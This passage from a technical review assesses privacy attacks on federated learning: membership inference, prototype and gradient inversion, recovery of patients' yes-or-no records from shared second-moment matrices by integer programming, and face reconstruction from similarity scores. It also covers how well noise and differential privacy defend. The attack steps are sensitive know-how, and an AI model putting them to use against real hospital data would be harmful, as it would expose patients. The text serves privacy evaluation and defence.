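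The privacy guarantee covers such combinations. Michel and colleagues derive limits on error rates which imply that no attack on an ε = 1 release can have an AUC above about 0.73 or find more than about 2.7% of members at 1% false positives. With Gaussian noise strong enough for δ = 10⁻⁵, even an attacker who knew every other record and combined all 20 rounds would reach an AUC of only about 0.56. The 2.9% on Digits slightly exceeds the 2.7% limit, but its standard deviation was 3.8 percentage points, and the guarantee doesn't cover what the attacker learns from the encoder.

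Wang and colleagues also report an "advantage", the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at one threshold. On Office-Caltech, it was still 0.27 at ε = 1, although the AUC was close to 0.5. They chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the same records they used to calculate the advantage. Choosing a threshold this way can make even random scores look informative, especially in small samples. The advantage was smaller on the larger datasets, at 0.15 on Digits and 0.11 on PACS.

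### What the reconstruction scores measure

The reconstruction attack is the optimisation search described earlier, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and up to 10,000 steps. Without noise, the cosine between the two embeddings was 0.9999. The search therefore found a matching embedding, but this does not show that it recovered the input. Wang and colleagues do not report how closely the reconstructed images resemble any training image.

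The cosine on Office-Caltech fell to 0.64 at ε = 1. It's hard to say how much information about the prototype remains without knowing the typical cosine between two unrelated images.

The percentages in the table are the share of reconstructions whose embedding is closest to the prototype of the target class. Guessing would give 10% on Office-Caltech and Digits and 14% on PACS. The share rises with the number of images per class, as expected, because larger classes need less noise. But a node normally labels each prototype with its class, so the attacker already knows the class. The 83% on Digits mainly shows that the noisy prototypes still represent their classes, which they must do to be useful for training, and it is little evidence of what an attacker could learn about any individual image.

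### Hiding a prototype among its neighbours

Instead of adding independent noise to its prototype, a node can send a stand-in that resembles other classes. Park and Yun (2024) designed *FedHide* to do this in systems that recognise people by face or voice. Each node has data from only one person, so its prototype represents that person directly. In their experiments on ordinary images, each node also had only one class.

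The node learns a true prototype w of length 1. It finds the K stand-ins from other nodes that are closest to w, averages them and scales the average to length 1 to get v. It then scales αw + (1 − α)v to length 1 and sends the result as its stand-in for w. Suppose w = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.1. The weighted sum is (0.64, 0.72), so the node sends (0.66, 0.75). The other nodes train their own prototypes to point away from this stand-in.

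Park and Yun define leakage as the percentage of stand-ins whose closest true prototype is their own. They measure accuracy on CIFAR-100 and equal error rate on VoxCeleb1 (voices) and VGGFace2 (faces). The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. They compare against FedAwS, an earlier method that sends true prototypes to the server.

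| What nodes send | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Leakage | Voice error rate | Leakage | Face error rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prototype (FedAwS) | 57.8% | 100% | 12.3% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 per entry | 46.5% | 98% | 14.9% | 99% | 12.4% | 94% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.3 per entry | 16.8% | 32% | 21.3% | 7% | 16.4% | 3% |
| Stand-in, α = 0.1, K = 10 (20 for faces) | 57.5% | 39% | 11.9% | 28% | 10.5% | 19% |
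| Stand-in, α = 0.01, K = 20 (50 for faces) | 57.6% | 4% | 15.0% | 0.8% | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On this measure, stand-ins are much better than noise. They reduce leakage on CIFAR-100 to 4% with almost no loss of accuracy, though the same setting raises the error rates for voices and faces by about 3 percentage points. Accuracy also rises more slowly during training when nodes hide more, either by lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 or by using more neighbours.

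Leakage doesn't depend only on how closely the message resembles the true prototype. With α = 0.01 and K = 10, the average cosine between a stand-in and its true prototype was 0.14, the same as with Gaussian noise of 0.3. But leakage was 10% for the stand-ins and 32% for the noise, probably because a stand-in is usually closer to the neighbours it was built from.

Low resemblance doesn't prevent recovery, because the attacker may be able to undo the mixing. The server has the stand-ins from which the node computed v. If it knows which ones the node used, the only other unknown is the length ℓ of the weighted sum before scaling. Writing s for the stand-in, the server has

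w = (ℓs − (1 − α)v)/α.

Since w has length 1, ℓ must satisfy a quadratic equation. In the example, the solutions are ℓ = 0.963, which gives the true prototype (1, 0), and ℓ = 0.830, which gives (0.12, −0.99). The server can reject the second candidate because it points away from v, which means v's components can't be its nearest neighbours. With α = 0.01, the calculation magnifies rounding errors a hundredfold, but 32-bit numbers are precise enough for this.

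The server would first have to work out which neighbours the node used. It could try the stand-ins closest to the one it received and check whether each solution has the assumed neighbours. Park and Yun don't test such an attack, but they acknowledge that an attacker who watches the messages might recover true prototypes by solving linear inverse problems, and that their method has no privacy guarantee. Leaving out this attack favours stand-ins in their comparison, because an attacker can't subtract independent Gaussian noise from a single message in this way.

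### Later experiments

*Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (2026) compares accuracy with noisy and noise-free prototypes, a comparison missing for VPDR. Adding noise to every entry, with a standard deviation equal to half the prototype's length, lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by at most 3.4 points across the reported settings, from 41.0% to 37.6%. In one setting, accuracy didn't fall at all. For a prototype with 512 numbers, such noise would be about 11 times as long as the prototype. Applying a random rotation to the prototypes instead lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 points. These small losses suggest that the models get little from the prototypes' exact values, so the results may not carry over to methods that depend more on those values. The noise experiment includes no attack and no formal guarantee.

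In intrusion-detection experiments by Chennoufi and colleagues, noise made reconstruction less accurate but didn't eliminate the leak, and the F1 score stayed largely unchanged. Without noise, the average squared error in recovering a class-average record was 74 on one dataset and 67 on the other, compared with 1,113 and 1,380 for random guesses. They describe the noise as differential privacy, but the mechanism they give includes neither clipping nor an ε.

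*FedPix* (2026) plots model accuracy against the success of a membership attack, although its nodes share compressed data rather than prototypes. Across its 12 settings on CIFAR-10, model accuracy ranged from 37% to 65%, and the attacker classified 49% to 58% of records correctly. *FedPix* warns that an attack accuracy near 50% measures only how well that one attack worked and does not guarantee privacy in general.

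The closest medical experiment is *FedDP-PALD*, in which five nodes send noisy prototypes computed from chest X-rays and heart recordings. The server trains a generator of artificial embeddings on these prototypes, then trains a diagnostic classifier on the generated embeddings. The table shows how well an attacker can identify members from the prototypes and how well the classifier separates abnormal cases from normal ones.

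| Privacy budget | Membership AUC | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.623 | 0.86 |
| ε = 8 | 0.509 | 0.87 |
| ε = 4 | 0.507 | 0.88 |
| ε = 2 | 0.503 | 0.91 |
| ε = 1 | 0.502 | 0.91 |

The apparent improvement in diagnosis as noise increases is well within the variation between runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.08 over only three training runs of the classifier. The experiment also trained a new generator for each privacy budget, so differences between generators may hide the harm that noise does to diagnosis. Sampling embeddings directly from the prototypes avoids this problem. The diagnostic AUC then fell from 0.951 without noise to 0.944 at ε = 4, also well within the variation between runs.

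Even at ε = 8, noise made the membership attack on the prototypes little better than random guessing. But the nodes also exchanged model weights without noise, and an attack based on the model's loss on each record had an AUC of 0.585. An attacker with access to those weights would therefore do almost as well as one with the unprotected prototypes.

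## Experiments on second-moment and similarity matrices

Infinitely many tables of three or more records can share the same sums and second moments, but only if the entries can take any value. Many clinical variables are limited to certain values, such as positive or negative for a test result, and this restriction is often enough to recover every patient's record at a small site.

### Recovering patients from yes-or-no variables

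*Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) studies hospitals that fit a joint regression after a single upload. Each hospital has a table X of raw clinical variables instead of embeddings, with one patient per row, and uploads the second-moment matrix XᵀX, which the paper calls a Gram matrix.

The example is a cardiology site with three patients, taken from a public collection of COVID-19 tests. The variables are whether the patient tested positive, was male, and used drive-through testing. The site's matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

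With yes-or-no variables, every entry is a count. The diagonal shows that one patient tested positive, one was male and nobody used the drive-through. The entry for positive and male is zero, so no patient was both. The three patients were therefore a woman who tested positive, a man who tested negative and a woman who tested negative. The matrix doesn't reveal their order, but anyone who knows that a particular man was tested there learns that he tested negative. A quarter of the sites in the collection had at most four patients.

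For larger tables, Hanada and colleagues use a 0–1 integer programme, a set of linear equations whose unknowns can only be 0 or 1:

1. List every possible combination of answers. Three variables allow eight patterns, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Write Uᵣⱼ for the value of variable j in pattern r.
2. For each patient i and pattern r, let aᵢᵣ be 1 if the patient has that pattern and 0 otherwise. Each patient has exactly one pattern, so that patient's values of aᵢᵣ must add up to 1.
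3. For every pair of variables j and k, require the sum of aᵢᵣUᵣⱼUᵣₖ over all patients and patterns to equal the matrix entry for j and k.
4. Let a standard solver find any assignment that satisfies all the equations.

The solution is correct if only one table fits the matrix. With two variables, the matrix and the number of patients determine how many patients have each combination of answers, however large the hospital. With three variables, a second table fits only if the true one contains all of (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), or all of (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Exchanging one set of four for the other leaves the matrix unchanged. An attacker can therefore recover the table of any site with three variables and at most three patients. If the answers are independent coin flips, the matrix determines the table in 99% of cases with four patients, 53% with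 ten and 5% with twenty.

### How much noise stops the attack, and what it costs

Hanada and colleagues simulated sites with 2 to 20 patients and 3, 5 or 10 coin-flip variables, repeating each setting 10,000 times. They added Gaussian noise to the matrix, rounded the entries to whole numbers and ran the solver. Without noise, the solver often recovered the whole table, especially at small sites. With noise, it did so much less often, and almost never at what they consider moderate privacy levels. The share of individual entries recovered also fell as the noise grew, though guessing alone would get half of them right.

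The paper shows the rates only as curves, but the noise limits how high they can be. This attack can recover the full dataset only if every entry of the noisy matrix rounds to its true value. The table gives the probability of that, assuming the experiments average the noise on matching entries above and below the diagonal, as the paper's method prescribes. The paper quotes privacy levels as ε₀, but the actual ε is 2pε₀, where p is the number of variables.

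| ε₀ | Actual ε, 3 / 5 / 10 variables | Noise on a diagonal entry | All entries round correctly, 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 10 / 20 | 3.1 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 4 | 24 / 40 / 80 | 0.78 | 3% | under 0.1% | near 0 |
| 8 | 48 / 80 / 160 | 0.39 | 42% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 72 / 120 / 240 | 0.26 | 83% | 71% | 43% |
| 20 | 120 / 200 / 400 | 0.16 | over 99% | 99% | 99% |

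At ε = 24, differential privacy lets one patient's record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 26 billion. The noise defeats this attack but provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. With three variables and the paper's δ of 0.01, the same formula would require noise of about 19 per entry at ε = 1, while the counts at a three-patient site are at most 3.

A better attack would also tolerate more noise. Three patients with three variables can form only 120 different tables, ignoring the order of the patients. An attacker could compare the noisy matrix with the matrix each table would produce and choose the closest, instead of rounding each entry separately.

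To measure the loss of accuracy, Hanada and colleagues simulated regressions with six variables. Four-fifths of the sites had 2 to 10 patients, and the rest had 50 to 100. The next table shows the average standard error the method calculates for one coefficient, divided by the coefficient's true variation between runs. A value of 1 is ideal.

| Number of sites | No noise | ε₀ = 4 | ε₀ = 8 | ε₀ = 12 | ε₀ = 16 |
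|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 | 1,349 | 1,206 | 308 | 49 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1,556 | 298 | 20 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 1,095 | 33 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 409 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The very large values probably come from runs in which noise made the combined matrix almost impossible to invert. Averaging over more sites prevents this. Adding noise only to three sensitive variables also helps, giving a ratio of 0.98 with 50 sites at ε₀ = 8, but it leaves the other three unprotected.

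The results on real data look better. Hanada and colleagues used 15,524 COVID-19 test records from 88 clinics to relate a measure of viral load to age, sex and drive-through testing. At ε₀ = 4, which gives an actual ε of 32 for their four-term model, noise moved the coefficient vector by less than 0.05 and increased the standard errors by a factor of at most 1.5. According to their theory, the squared error from noise is proportional to 1/(Kε²) for K sites, so reaching ε = 1 with the same error would take about 1,000 times as many clinics.

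The guarantee may not cover the whole upload either. To account for differences between sites, each hospital also sends a matrix T, in which each entry is the product of two variables' totals. Suppose 50 of 100 patients tested positive. The entry for that total multiplied by itself is 50² = 2,500. Replacing one negative patient with a positive one raises it to 51² = 2,601, while the matching entry of XᵀX rises by only 1. Hanada and colleagues say they used the calibration for XᵀX throughout, which would add far too little noise to T.

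### What second-order statistics add to accuracy

In GH-OFL and FedCGS, nodes send second moments of embeddings because a classifier works better when it accounts for how the features vary together. Turazza and colleagues compared several versions with a frozen ResNet-18. All the nodes upload class sums and counts, and the table shows what else they upload. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits.

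| Additional upload | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares of each feature, per class | 78.8% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| One pooled second-moment matrix, FedCGS | 64.0% | 40.0% | 57.8% |
| One pooled second-moment matrix, GH-OFL | 86.1% | 63.9% | 62.2% |
| One second-moment matrix per class, GH-OFL | 84.4% | 66.5% | 55.3% |

Using the pooled matrix instead of per-feature variances raises accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 23 on SVHN. However, the variance figures for both datasets match, to two decimals, those reported for an encoder pretrained on scenes instead of objects, so one set is probably a copying error. The ranking is the same with the scene encoder, where accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 55.5% with variances, 64.1% with a pooled matrix and 64.9% with one matrix per class. On SVHN it was 39.2%, 62.9% and 57.2%, respectively.

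The FedCGS figures come from Guan and colleagues. In their own comparison, FedCGS beat FedPFT on all three datasets, by 2 to 8 points on the CIFAR datasets and by 14 to 15 on SVHN. When Turazza and colleagues ran FedCGS on CIFAR-10, it reached 76.6%, still about 10 points below GH-OFL with the same encoder. Both servers receive exactly the same statistics, so GH-OFL achieves its higher accuracy without any further loss of privacy. The FedCGS server measures covariance around the overall mean, while the GH-OFL server measures it around each class mean and stabilises the estimate.

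Sending a matrix for every class exposes more information than sending one pooled matrix, and it doesn't reliably help. In another experiment, Turazza and colleagues first projected the embeddings to 256 numbers. Per-class matrices reached 48.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.5% for the pooled matrix. On AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, per-class matrices reached 68.2% and the pooled matrix 88.9%. The gap on CIFAR-100 may arise because it has only 500 training images per class, too few to estimate a large covariance matrix well, but that explanation is less likely for AG News. Per-class matrices helped most clearly on the deliberately corrupted images described earlier.

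Turazza and colleagues warn that adding noise at each node harms the results, but they don't test this. The results of Hanada and colleagues support the warning, since noise disrupted a regression with only six variables when there were few sites.

### Estimating covariances from class means

FedCOF avoids sending second-moment matrices because its server estimates each class's covariance from the scatter of the nodes' class means. For K nodes with class means m₁, …, m_K over n₁, …, n_K records, and overall class mean m, Goswami and colleagues estimate the covariance as

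(1/(K − 1)) · Σₖ nₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ.

Suppose three hospitals each have ten pneumonia patients, and the hospitals' averages for one feature are 4, 5 and 6. The overall mean is 5, and the estimated variance is (10 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 10 × 1)/2 = 10.

The table compares three methods with 100 nodes and a frozen ResNet-18. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of 200 classes of object.

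| What the nodes send and how the server uses it | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Total upload, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means, used directly | 53.8% | 37.2% | 5.9 MB |
| Class sums and a second-moment matrix | 63.5% | 45.9% | 110.2 MB |
| Class means, with estimated covariances (FedCOF) | 63.3% | 46.4% | 5.9 MB |

The covariance estimate for any one class is poor. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, each class appears at about 29 nodes on average, too few to estimate a 512-by-512 matrix well. But the classifier uses only a weighted sum of the 100 class estimates, which together draw on 2,870 means. The server also adds a constant to the diagonal of each estimate to stabilise it. In a separate test with three other encoders, sending the real covariances instead of estimating them improved accuracy by at most 1 point on the four datasets divided among 100 nodes.

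FedCOF assumes that patients with the same disease have the same distribution of embeddings at every hospital. Suppose two hospitals have 500 pneumonia patients each, and their scanners shift a feature by +1 and −1. Even if the true variance is 1, the scanner difference adds 500 + 500 = 1,000 to FedCOF's variance estimate. Goswami and colleagues tested FedCOF on six nodes, each with images in a different style, such as paintings or sketches. Its accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 65.8% for using the means directly and 81.9% for second-moment matrices. A small group of hospitals with different scanners resembles this experiment more than the one with 100 nodes.

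Sending ten means per class instead of one raised accuracy to 78.8%, but averaging over smaller groups makes membership easier to detect. Splitting a class of 800 patients into ten groups of 80 raises the membership AUC from 0.71 to 0.96 under the idealised tracing formula, assuming the attacker knows which group to test.

### Separating mixed embeddings

Guan and colleagues tested whether a server could reconstruct an image from the FedCGS upload of a node with only four images, all of aquarium fish. The attack produced a clear reconstruction from the embedding of a single image but a poor one from the uploaded statistics. The inversion method therefore works on individual embeddings, which some of the prototype experiments did not check, and the obstacle was recovering those embeddings from the statistics. With four records, the second-moment matrix already reveals the four-dimensional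 subspace that contains their embeddings, so the attacker only needs to find the individual embeddings within it.

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) solves a similar problem for gradients, the training signals that nodes send in many federated methods. The name refers to the task of separating voices at a party using recordings from several microphones, each of which picks up a different mixture. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for each neuron is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs over all the images in a batch. If X holds the inputs, one image per row, the gradients are G = AX, where A holds the unknown weights in these sums. Each row of G is therefore a mixture of the inputs, like the recording from one microphone.

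The attack uses independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals:

1. Centre and rescale the gradients to remove correlations between the mixtures.
2. Look for combinations of the rows whose values are as far from a normal distribution as possible. Adding independent signals usually brings the result closer to normal, so a very non-normal combination is more likely to be a single signal.
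3. Penalise combinations that resemble one another, so that the search doesn't find the same image repeatedly.
4. For embeddings, favour vectors with many zeros and with all their values of one sign. Many networks replace negative values with zero, so their embeddings have this form.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-16, an image network, with batches of 32 to 1,024 ImageNet photographs. In most cases, the recovered embeddings had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals. They then reconstructed images from these embeddings by optimisation, with an average LPIPS of 0.483 for batches of 32 and 0.509 for batches of 1,024, so the attack hardly weakened as batches grew. An earlier attack, which searches directly for images that reproduce the gradient, scored 0.536 for batches of 32 and 0.652 for batches of 256, and ran out of memory on larger batches.

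The same separation step could plausibly work on a second-moment matrix, although there seems to be no published test. If a node has fewer records than features, the attacker can factorise ZᵀZ into HᵀH, where H has one row per record. The true embeddings are then Z = QH for some unknown n-by-n rotation or reflection Q, so each row of H is a mixture of patients' embeddings, just as each row of G is a mixture of a layer's inputs. The problem is easier than with gradients in one respect, because Q must be a rotation or reflection, while A can be almost any table of weights.

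For example, suppose two patients have the embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1), and the attacker knows that embeddings never contain negative values. Rotating the pair by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 1.5, 2.23) and (−0.5, 2.6, −0.13), which the attacker can rule out because the second embedding has negative values. Any other rotation that mixes the two embeddings also produces a negative value, because each has a zero where the other has a positive number. The matrix and the knowledge that embeddings are never negative therefore determine both embeddings, up to order.

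Real hospital data would be harder to separate. The method works best when the signals are unrelated, but X-rays of one disease have similar embeddings. The method also has fewer values per image to work with, since FedCGS embeddings have 512, while VGG-16 passes 25,088 to its first fully connected layer. If the hospital has more records than features, there are fewer mixtures than records, and this method can't separate them. Kariyappa and colleagues describe an equivalent limit for gradients, where the batch can't be larger than the number of neurons in the layer.

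Noise far too weak for a useful privacy guarantee was enough to stop their particular attack, as in the experiments of Hanada and colleagues. In a test on a small network with batches of eight images, noise corresponding to ε = 6,056 raised LPIPS from 0.08 to 0.47, and noise corresponding to ε = 607 raised it to 0.72.

### Faces from similarity scores, and translation between encoders

The similarity matrix of private samples determines their embeddings up to an unknown rotation, which an attacker can resolve using known samples. In *From Scores to Face Templates*, Mohanty, Sarkar and Kasturi (2007) reconstructed faces from a recognition system's similarity scores. They used scores between known faces to build a linear model of how the system compares images. They then placed the target in that model using its scores against the known faces, and inverted the model to get an image. With at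 most 600 scores, the reconstructed image had a 73% chance of being accepted as the target by a commercial system set to accept 1% of impostors.

In *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked commercial services using scores against only about 100 fixed faces. They chose faces with nearly perpendicular embeddings, so each score provided mostly new information.

These attacks correspond to the case where a node describes private records by their similarities to public anchors. The known faces fix the rotation, and the attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights. The attacks are not evidence that an attacker could reconstruct faces from only a matrix of similarities among unknown people. With only that matrix, the attacker would first have to identify enough of the people or find another way to align the embeddings.

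*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that translates text embeddings from one encoder to another without needing any text embedded by both. It trains a translator to produce embeddings that are indistinguishable from the second encoder's real ones, return to the originals when translated back, and preserve the similarities between texts. The translated embeddings had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the correct ones and contained enough information to reveal parts of the original texts.

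To an attacker, embeddings with an unknown rotation are like the output of an unfamiliar encoder. Vec2vec therefore suggests that an attacker could align them with a known encoder without first identifying any patients. The alignment should be simpler than in the vec2vec experiments if the attacker has the hospital's own encoder, since the two sets of embeddings differ only by a rotation. But the main experiments used about a million texts per encoder, while a hospital may have only a few thousand records. The attacker would also need reference data that resemble the hospital's patients.

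For a matrix over public anchors, as in Eklund's proposal, undoing the rotation would reveal only how the node's model represents public samples.

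## Experiments on leakage through public-sample outputs and low-rank model updates

No one has published an attack on anchor similarity matrices, so the closest evidence comes from federated distillation, where nodes send their models' class scores on public samples instead of the models' weights. These scores, also called logits, are the numbers a classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities.

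### Recovering faces from class scores

In FedMD, each node trains on private and public data, then sends the server its class scores for the public samples. The server averages the scores and returns them, and the nodes train to match the averages. Takahashi, Liu and Liu attacked this method in *Breaching FedMD* (2023). Their server wants to know what a person in a node's private photographs looks like:

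1. The server trains its own classifier on the public images.
2. For every public image, it now has two lists of scores, one from its own model and one from the node's. It trains an inversion network to turn such a pair back into the image.
3. The node's model should be very confident about a private photograph, because it trained on it, while the server's model should be unsure. The server writes down the pair of outputs it would expect for a private photograph of the target.
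4. It feeds this pair to the inversion network, which produces a face.

With 1,000 people and the settings in the experiments, the expected pair of probabilities for the target is 100% from the node's model and 0.12% from the server's model. The server's model gives each other person 0.10%. With ten nodes, the server makes one reconstruction per node and keeps the one that is cleanest and least like the others.

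The public data included pictures of the 200 targets that were blurred in FaceScrub, taken in youth in LAG, and had masks added in LFW. The server could use image-editing networks to roughly undo these changes and push its reconstructions towards the edited images. An attack succeeded if the reconstruction was closer to the average of the target's private photographs than to the average of anyone else's. The table also covers DS-FL, where the public images have no labels, and FedGEMS, which trains a larger model at the server.

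| Success rate | FaceScrub | LAG | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD, one node | 94.0% | 60.0% | 99.5% |
| FedMD, ten nodes | 74.5% | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| FedMD, ten nodes, without the edited pictures | 70.0% | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| DS-FL, ten nodes | 62.5% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| FedGEMS, ten nodes | 20.0% | 26.5% | 71.5% |
| Attack on gradients in federated averaging, ten nodes | 95.0% | 98.5% | 85.5% |

Class scores therefore leaked less than gradients, but still a good deal. Some of the success may come from the public pictures. When the server relied heavily on the edited pictures, the success rate on LFW rose to 100%, probably because removing a mask already gives a good likeness. Leaving out the edited pictures doesn't fully remove the public pictures' influence, since the nodes' models also trained on the altered pictures and the targets' names.

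Takahashi and colleagues note that the attack recovers a representative image of each class, not an exact photograph. In face recognition, each class is one person, so the image is a likeness of that person. If the classes were diseases, the attack would produce, for example, a typical pneumonia X-ray, which would reveal little about any one patient.

### Class shares and membership in federated distillation

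Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, attacked FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus. They found that the server can estimate the share of each class in a node's training data by averaging the node's predicted probabilities over a balanced public set. This works because a model tends to favour the classes it saw most often in training. One model trained mostly on cats and trucks assigned pictures of horses an average probability of 22% for "cat" and 7% for "truck".

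With ten nodes and very uneven shares of CIFAR-10, the estimate for DS-FL was off by an average of 16 percentage points in the worst class, compared with 57 for random guesses. A hospital that withholds its class counts may therefore still reveal them approximately.

For membership inference, the server adds the target record to the public set, and every node returns its scores for the record. The server converts the probability p that a node assigns to the correct class into log(p/(1 − p)), then compares this value with the values from reference models that didn't train on the record. Suppose the reference models average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target node gives p = 0.99. The node's value is 4.6, about three standard deviations above the average, so the record was probably in its training data.

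The reference models can be other nodes' models if the nodes have similar class shares. Otherwise, the server trains student models to imitate the target node's scores on the rest of the public set. A student tends to agree with the node's model more on records the node never used than on members. The table shows results for the version with student models on DS-FL.

| Private data | Members found at 1% false positives, fairly even classes | AUC | Members found, very uneven classes | AUC |
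|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.8% | 0.90 | 12.9% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the public set | 34.6% | 0.90 | 11.3% | 0.69 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 17.3% | 0.86 | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5.9% | 0.67 | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.9% | 0.54 | 1.4% | 0.52 |

The large differences between datasets suggest that leakage depends mainly on how much the nodes' models overfit. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, increasing training from two to six passes over the private data in each round raised the share of members found from 8% to 15%.

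A node could withhold scores for public samples that are also in its private data. The server can still train a student model to imitate the node and query that model instead, or query the node with slightly altered copies of the target sample. At a 1% false positive rate, the first attack found 4.5% of members and the second found 4.2%, compared with 20% to 22% when nodes answered every query. However, withholding scores only for the node's own records reveals that they are members, so the node would have to withhold other scores too.

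Differentially private training stopped most of the membership leakage but greatly reduced accuracy. The weakest noise, with ε above 10,000, cut the share of members found from 15.8% to 2.9% and accuracy from 59% to 49%. At ε = 231, accuracy was only 21%. Shi, Ouyang and Wang used a high clipping bound of 10, and the noise grows with this bound, so better-tuned training might lose less accuracy.

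### Membership inference from outputs on other images

An anchor similarity matrix normally contains no target record, so the more relevant question is whether a model's outputs on other samples reveal its members. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested this directly. Their attacker has only a model's scores on a set of images that the model didn't train on, and proceeds as follows:

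1. Train thousands of models on random subsets of similar data, so that the target record is in about half of them.
2. For each of the other images, compare the scores from models trained with the target and models trained without it. Use the score for the target's class, even if the image belongs to another class.
3. Keep the ten images whose average scores differ most between the two groups.
4. Calculate how likely the attacked model's scores on these images are under each group, and choose the more likely one.

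This attack identified membership with 73% accuracy for one picture of a red parrot, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten most informative images showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had shifted the model's outputs for them slightly towards "bird".

Typical records leaked much less. Over all CIFAR-10 targets, the attack found 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, ten times what guessing would find. But some records, including some hospital discharge records in Texas-100, were almost as exposed as under a direct attack on the model.

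Jagielski and colleagues also trained student models on these scores and attacked the students. This worked better than attacking the scores directly. A student can't contain more information about the private records than the scores it learned from, so training apparently made the information easier to extract. A server could try the same with anchor similarities, since the server in FLESD already trains an encoder on them.

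Later work on language models gives another reason to distrust a weak attack. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) examines student models that write their own answers while a teacher model, which can see a private reference answer, corrects their word probabilities. On one mathematics model, the standard test, which uses the probability the student assigns to the reference answer, had an AUC of only 0.52.

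The attack instead samples eight new answers from the student and compares each word's probability with the highest probability given to it by eight reference models trained without the record. Across 15 models for mathematics, medical questions and programming, the average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each model. The best earlier attack reached 0.826 when it also used the sampled answers, so most of the improvement came from testing those answers. A server that receives only anchor similarities can't sample outputs this way, but it can choose which similarities to test.

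### What carries over to anchor similarity matrices

These experiments show that a model's outputs can leak private data even when the inputs are public. They don't measure how much an anchor matrix leaks, because all the attacks use class scores or word probabilities, which the matrix doesn't contain.

The face attack depends on setting the node's score for the target's class to 100%, but the matrix has no such score. The method for estimating class shares has no direct equivalent for the matrix either. A server could simulate nodes with different class shares and train a model to predict those shares from the nodes' matrices, but nobody seems to have tried this.

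The parrot effect is more likely to carry over. If training on one parrot makes the model's output for a red car more bird-like, it probably also moves the car's embedding towards those of birds, which would raise the cosine between a red-car anchor and a bird anchor. The size of such changes relative to the ordinary variation between training runs is unknown.

The membership test on an inserted record might also work here if the attacker can propose the target record as an anchor. Each node's matrix would then contain the target's similarity to every other anchor, and the server could check whether one node's row for the target differs from the others'. This gives hospitals a reason to fix the anchors before training and to exclude from them any patient who might be in a node's data.

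The matrix's small size relative to a model is little reassurance that it protects private data. Ten scores were enough for the attack on the parrot, and a matrix over 200 anchors has 19,900 distinct cosines. In most of the distillation experiments, a node sent 50,000 numbers a round, one score per class for ten classes on each of 5,000 public samples.

### An experiment that would settle the question

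Researchers could adapt the design of Jagielski and colleagues to anchor matrices. They would train, say, 2,000 models from the same pretrained transformer, each on a random half of a private dataset, and compute each model's anchor matrix. Each record would then be in the training data of about 1,000 models. For each target record, they would use half the models to find the cosines that differ most between models trained with the record and models trained without it, and the other half to test whether those cosines reveal membership.

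The attack needs separate test models because it would seem to work on the models used to select the cosines even if the record had no effect. With 500 models in each group, chance alone would make the largest gap among 19,900 cosines about a quarter of a standard deviation. Real effects needn't be much larger to matter, since ten independent cosines that each shift by 0.4 standard deviations would identify membership with 74% accuracy.

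With 1,000 test models, the accuracy for each record would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to find badly exposed patients. Measuring the true positive rate at 1% false positives would require combining results over many records, because 1% of the 500 test models without a given record is only five.

The researchers should run the same kind of attack on other messages from the same models: the embeddings of the anchors, their class averages, class scores on the anchors, and prototypes of the private records. This would separate the effect of using public samples from the effect of sending cosines. It would also show whether the attack can work at all. If it failed on the Gram matrix but succeeded on the embeddings, that would be evidence that the matrix reveals less than the embeddings do. If it failed on everything, the models might have memorised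 too little, or the attack might be too weak.

The results will depend on how many records a node has, so the experiment should include nodes with about 30 patients as well as nodes with thousands. It should also vary the number of anchors and training rounds, and include unusual patients.

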